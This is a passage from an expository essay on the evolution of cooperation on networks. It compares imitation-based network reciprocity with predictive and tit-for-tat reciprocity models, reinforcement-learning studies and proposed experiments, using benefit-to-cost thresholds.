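which is about √δ when δ is small. The equation is slightly rough because it gives every absent cooperator the same average chance of returning. With δ = 0.05 it yields P = 0.205, whereas an average absence of 4.56 rounds means one exploitation every 5.56 rounds, or 0.18. The condition on b/c is therefore a little too strict.

With δ = 0.01, P is 0.096 and P/(1 − P) is 0.106. If one of four neighbours cooperates, the threshold is 1 + 4 × 0.106, or about 1.4. Other cases give:

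| Cooperating neighbours | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 100 | Half, for any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/c needed if δ = 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| b/c needed if δ = 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 26.7 | 1.5 |

The last column shows how much this differs from the rule b/c > k. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, a cooperator's advantage is b − kc whether cooperators are rare or common. Here, k matters only through the share of neighbours who cooperate. Having few neighbours helps when cooperators are rare, because one cooperator is a quarter of a neighbourhood of four but only a hundredth of a neighbourhood of a hundred. Once half of all players cooperate, players with four neighbours and players with a hundred face the same threshold.

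Looking ahead also turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which a player does better to cooperate if enough others do. With δ = 0.01 and b/c = 1.5, the threshold is 21% of its neighbours, so one cooperator in four is enough but one in eight is not. Everyone defecting and everyone cooperating are both stable. This fits Roca et al.'s finding that, under best response, the network had no effect in the prisoner's dilemma but could matter in a stag hunt.

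### Why players need both reciprocity and foresight

If cooperators never stay away from defectors, P is 1 and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough, so unconditional cooperators die out in this model too, on every network.

Looking one round ahead is not enough either. Neighbours decide whether to play in the next round based on what has already happened, so defecting in that round saves c in each game without reducing the number of games. The earliest loss comes in the round after, when the exploited neighbours stay away.

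Suppose two reciprocal cooperators have been helping each other and one of them considers defecting, with h = 2. If it keeps cooperating, it earns 2(b − c) from this neighbour. If it defects, it earns b in the first round and, with probability δ, another b in the second. It keeps cooperating if

2(b − c) > (1 + δ)b, or b/c > 2/(1 − δ).

For a player whose neighbours all cooperate, the threshold is 2.1 when δ = 0.05, and it falls to 1.4 if the player looks five rounds ahead. It is harder to get a defector to start cooperating, because a neighbour it has just exploited will hardly play with it in the next few rounds, whatever it does. A defector with a short horizon therefore has little time to benefit from switching.

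### Starting from ten cooperators

Dercole and his co-authors simulated 1,000 players with h between 2 and 5, and 1% of the players cooperated at first. The networks were grids, random networks and scale-free networks with 4 or 8 neighbours on average, along with rings and a complete network. They did 100 runs of 10,000 rounds for each setting.

Cooperation spread on every type of network if b/c was high enough. Cooperators gained ground on average above one threshold and always took over above a second, higher one. Between the two, most runs ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and most of the others settled below 20% cooperation. Both thresholds rose when the average number of neighbours doubled from 4 to 8, and fell when players looked further ahead. Under pairwise comparison with strong selection, the same 1% start had led to full defection almost everywhere.

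The complete network was the hardest for cooperators, and Dercole and his co-authors had to try b/c ratios from 20 to 60 there, compared with 1 to 6 on the sparse networks. The long-horizon condition accounts for the difference. With ten cooperators, a defector on the complete network has ten cooperating neighbours out of 999, so it switches only if b/c is above 26.7. When half the players cooperated initially, the thresholds were lower and differed less between networks, as expected if k matters only through the share of cooperating neighbours.

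Even one cooperator can be enough for cooperation to spread. It has no cooperating neighbour, so it will defect when it revises unless one of its k neighbours revises first and joins it. If revisions are rare and b/c is high enough for any of the neighbours to join, the chance that one does so in time is about 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 80% with four neighbours. By comparison, the rule b/c > k guarantees only that a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N is above 1/N.

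Hubs play a different role here than under imitation. A single cooperating neighbour can't persuade a defecting hub with 100 neighbours to cooperate until the ratio reaches 11.6, so hubs that start as defectors hold cooperation back. On scale-free networks with randomly placed cooperators, it was slightly easier for cooperation to get started, because many players have few neighbours, but much harder for it to take over completely.

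Uneven networks help cooperation if the first cooperators are hubs. Suppose a cooperating hub has 100 neighbours, each linked only to the hub, with δ = 0.01 and b/c = 4. A b/c of 1.1 would be enough to convert each neighbour when it revises. The hub will keep cooperating if at least four neighbours have joined it before it revises, which has a probability of about 96%. In the simulations, placing the first cooperators on hubs lowered both thresholds, but only moderately.

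### How much the players have to know

The model assumes that its rules are common knowledge. A defector has to understand that an absent neighbour is a cooperator who will come back, and how soon. Dercole and his co-authors call the prediction rule a modelling assumption that they deliberately did not base on experiments, and suggest that people might approximate it by intuition.

The supplement to their paper tests how accurate the intuition must be. Random errors of up to 50% in predicted incomes hardly changed the results. The results also held when players had a moderate tendency to choose the worse strategy, making a switch that would gain them one unit 73% of the time. When they made it only 52.5% of the time, the advantage of sparse networks disappeared, and having more neighbours seemed to help cooperation instead. These tests cover mistakes in choosing a strategy, but not mistakes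 in carrying it out, such as accidentally defecting against a friend.

The assumption that neighbours never change is harder to defend. With δ = 0.05, a neighbour has a 23% chance of revising within five rounds, so the assumption introduces some error at the longest horizon in the simulations. The paper concedes that the assumption makes no sense over an infinite horizon, so the long-horizon condition is best read as a guide to which factors matter. That condition implies, for example, that slower revision always helps cooperators. It did in simulations with δ between 0.025 and 0.1, but if δ is close to zero and the horizon is finite, exploited cooperators practically never return, so defectors have nothing to gain by starting to cooperate.

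### The same idea with tit-for-tat

Staying away is an unusual form of reciprocity, so Della Rossa and colleagues replaced it with tit-for-tat, the standard strategy for repeated games. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then repeats the other player's last action. Players in their model either follow tit-for-tat or always defect, and they revise their strategy by predicting income over h rounds, as before. A player that switches from defection to tit-for-tat begins by cooperating with all its neighbours, because it has no other way to signal the change.

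Take a defector with four neighbours, one of whom follows tit-for-tat, and let h be 4. If it switches, its predicted income is:

| Round | What happens | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It helps all four, and the tit-for-tat neighbour is still retaliating | −4c |
| 2 | The neighbour helps, and the player retaliates | b |
| 3 | The player helps, and the neighbour retaliates | −c |
| 4 | The neighbour helps, and the player retaliates | b |

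The total is 2b − 5c, so the player gains from switching if b/c is above 2.5. With a fifth round the player would lose another c and the threshold would rise to 3, so looking further ahead does not always favour switching.

The two players keep taking turns cooperating as long as both follow tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat can therefore take over the whole population while only half of all actions are cooperative, and cooperation levelled off at one half in the simulations.

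Two more forgiving versions avoid the problem. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Della Rossa and his co-authors also designed an intermediate version, in which only a player who has just switched forgives one defection, and only from neighbours it believes to be reciprocators. On a network where everyone has k neighbours, a single reciprocator can convert a neighbour if b/c is above:

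| Strategy | k = 4, h = 3 | k = 4, h = 5 | k = 8, h = 3 | k = 8, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4.5 | 2.75 | 8.5 | 4.75 |
| Intermediate version | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

(For tit-for-two-tats, the first reciprocator must not revise after the first round, or it will give up.)

In simulations with 1,000 players and a single initial reciprocator, the thresholds rose with the average number of neighbours for all three strategies. Uneven networks made little difference, though as before they made it slightly easier for cooperation to start and harder for it to take over.

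For classical tit-for-tat with h = 2, the condition for converting a neighbour is b/c > k, which matches the condition under death-birth updating only by coincidence. It arises here because the new reciprocator helps each of its k neighbours once, at a cost of c each, and one of them returns help worth b. Even when this condition holds, tit-for-tat can't take over with so short a horizon, because a player who is about to receive help and then return it does better to take the help and switch to defection.

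The share of reciprocators matters here too. If m of a defector's k neighbours are established reciprocators, then under the intermediate version it gains by switching if

b/c > 1 + (k/m)/(h − 1).

### Where the network effect comes from

In both models a player chooses one strategy for all its neighbours. If it could instead reciprocate with one neighbour and always defect against another, each link would be a separate two-player game. In the long-horizon condition, k and kC would then both be 1, and with δ = 0.01 a pair of cooperators would keep cooperating if b/c were above 1.1, however many other neighbours they had.

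The number of neighbours matters because a player who wants to cooperate with one reciprocator has to risk being exploited by all the defectors around it. People face this risk if they carry a general mood from one relationship to the next. If they treat each relationship separately, the models give no reason to expect a sparse network to support more cooperation than a dense one, provided that everyone can remember all their neighbours.

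Dercole and colleagues also argue that sparse, fixed networks make direct reciprocity possible. Direct reciprocity requires players to meet the same neighbours again and remember what each of them did, and the memory and calculation needed grow with the number of neighbours. This seems right, but it is a reason for limiting the number of partners, and separate pairs with no network between them would do even better. Connecting the pairs in a network lets cooperation spread from one to the next.

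### Reciprocity combined with copying

Reciprocity also lowers the threshold when players do copy successful neighbours. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, let neighbours play a repeated donation game, in which a strategy says how to respond to past actions. Players then copy strategies by death-birth updating, with rare random changes. Let τ be the benefit-to-cost ratio that a given network requires when the game has only one round. If neighbours interact indefinitely without errors, and strategies respond only to the neighbour's last action, more than half of all actions become cooperative if b/c is above

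(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5).

They also give a formula for strategies that respond to both players' last actions. On large networks where everyone has k neighbours, τ equals k, and the thresholds are:

| | Single round | Responds to neighbour's last action | Responds to both last actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| k = 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Very large well-mixed population | never | 5 | 2.2 |

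Sparse networks still help when cooperation is conditional, but they matter much less than they do for unconditional cooperators, and cooperation is possible without them. As in the predictive models, reciprocity accounts for much of the cooperation.

However, the figures in the middle column depend on players never carrying out the wrong action by mistake. If they do so even rarely, strategies that respond only to the neighbour's last action lose their advantage and the threshold goes back to τ. Strategies with longer memories did better, and Sun and colleagues found that these promoted cooperation more when the relationship was likely to last longer. The effect of mistakes is a reason to doubt the tit-for-tat results of Della Rossa and his co-authors, since their players never make them.

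### Learners who see the other player's last action

Players in the predictive models start out knowing how their society works, but reinforcement learners have to learn it from experience. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, simulated 32 agents, each with a small neural network that learned from that agent's payoffs. The game had a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. In each interaction, an agent met a randomly chosen neighbour and saw that neighbour's last action, but not who it was. An agent could therefore learn to always cooperate, always defect, do what the neighbour did last, or do the opposite.

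The learners ran for 100,000 rounds on 300 networks of three types. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than a fifth of all possible links existed (more than about six neighbours per agent). Denser scale-free networks also had more mutual defection. On small-world networks, which all had the same average number of neighbours, mutual defection stayed below 60% if the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and could exceed 90% if it was shorter than 3.

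Son and colleagues explain the effect of density by how much agents value future rewards. Against an opponent who repeats the agent's last move, cooperating is the better choice if the agent values the next payoff at more than c/b, here a fifth, of the present one. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent twice in a row, which has much the same effect as caring less about the future. They explain the effect of path length by how fast defection spreads between agents.

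These learners don't look at other agents' payoffs, so this is evidence that sparse networks can help cooperation without copying. The explanation based on path length is less certain. Replacing local links with random ones in a small-world network shortens paths, but it also removes triangles and makes the number of neighbours vary more between agents, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

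The learners are also not practising strict direct reciprocity, because the last action they see may have been directed at someone else. When they punish a defection, they are often responding to how an agent treated a third party. On a sparse network, the last action is more likely to have been directed at the agent who sees it. Cooperation also spread on a complete network when agents could choose their partners, so cooperation does not require a sparse network.

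Seeing what others did seems to matter. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) put reinforcement learners on a grid with four neighbours each and let them see only their own last action. These learners cooperated little, even in the weak prisoner's dilemma, unless the reward they learned from included their own reputation for cooperating. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but a learner that cannot see what its neighbours do cannot reciprocate.

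### Is it still network reciprocity?

Whether conditional cooperation without copying counts as network reciprocity depends on whether the term describes a result or an explanation. In a 2018 preprint, Dercole and colleagues called their mechanism "networked rational reciprocity" and described it as substantially different from network reciprocity. By 2019 they had dropped this name and defined network reciprocity as an outcome. Under that definition, any model shows network reciprocity if cooperation succeeds once b/c is large enough relative to the number of neighbours.

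The name fits as a description of a result, because cooperation does better in these models on a sparse fixed network than in a well-mixed population. But the resemblance to b/c > k is loose, since the definition includes any threshold that rises with the number of neighbours, whether by 1 for each extra neighbour or by 0.1.

"Network reciprocity" is a misleading explanation of cooperation in the predictive models. Nowak's five rules list direct reciprocity and network reciprocity as separate mechanisms, and network reciprocity was attractive because nobody had to remember or retaliate. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* still introduces it through players who copy more successful neighbours. In the predictive models, cooperators recognise each neighbour and stop helping exploiters, and cooperation fails if they don't. "Direct reciprocity on a network" would be a more accurate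 name, and it would make clear that these models do not answer the objection to copying for unconditional cooperators.

### How an experiment could tell the explanations apart

Dercole's group and Della Rossa's both propose experiments in which people can choose a separate action for each neighbour and can decline to play. In the large Spanish experiments, a player who defected to protect themselves from two exploiters looked the same as one who wanted to exploit everybody. Dercole's group cites an experiment by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson in which separate choices raised cooperation on fixed networks. The proposed experiments would show whether people reciprocate and whether they have a general mood. But if people fully used the freedom to treat neighbours differently, the number of neighbours should stop mattering, which would be awkward for the models.

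Telling reciprocity from imitation requires changing something that matters to one and not the other. People might also reciprocate out of habit, without predicting anything, as in the moody rule. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Change to the experiment | People copy successful neighbours | People reciprocate and look ahead | People reciprocate out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
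| Hide neighbours' payoffs | Advantage of fixed neighbours disappears | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
| Announce the last round in advance | No change | Cooperation collapses at the end | No change |
| Surround a player with programmed neighbours who always cooperate | Player keeps cooperating | Player learns to defect | Player keeps cooperating |

In the last row, the programmed neighbours always cooperate. A player who copies keeps cooperating because it has only cooperators to copy, and a habitual reciprocator does so because none of its neighbours defect. A player who looks ahead has no reason to keep cooperating once it realises that its neighbours never retaliate. With four such neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, it earns 20 a round by defecting and 16 by cooperating. If the programmed neighbours played tit-for-tat instead, all three kinds of player would cooperate, so comparing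 the two sets of neighbours isolates the effect of foresight.

Grujić and Lenaerts already hid payoffs from some players on a grid, and cooperation fell to about 30% whether or not players could see them. But they had no group with reshuffled neighbours, so they could not test whether hiding payoffs removes an advantage of fixed neighbours. Hiding payoffs would be more informative on rings with two neighbours per player and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, where Rand and his colleagues did find such an advantage.
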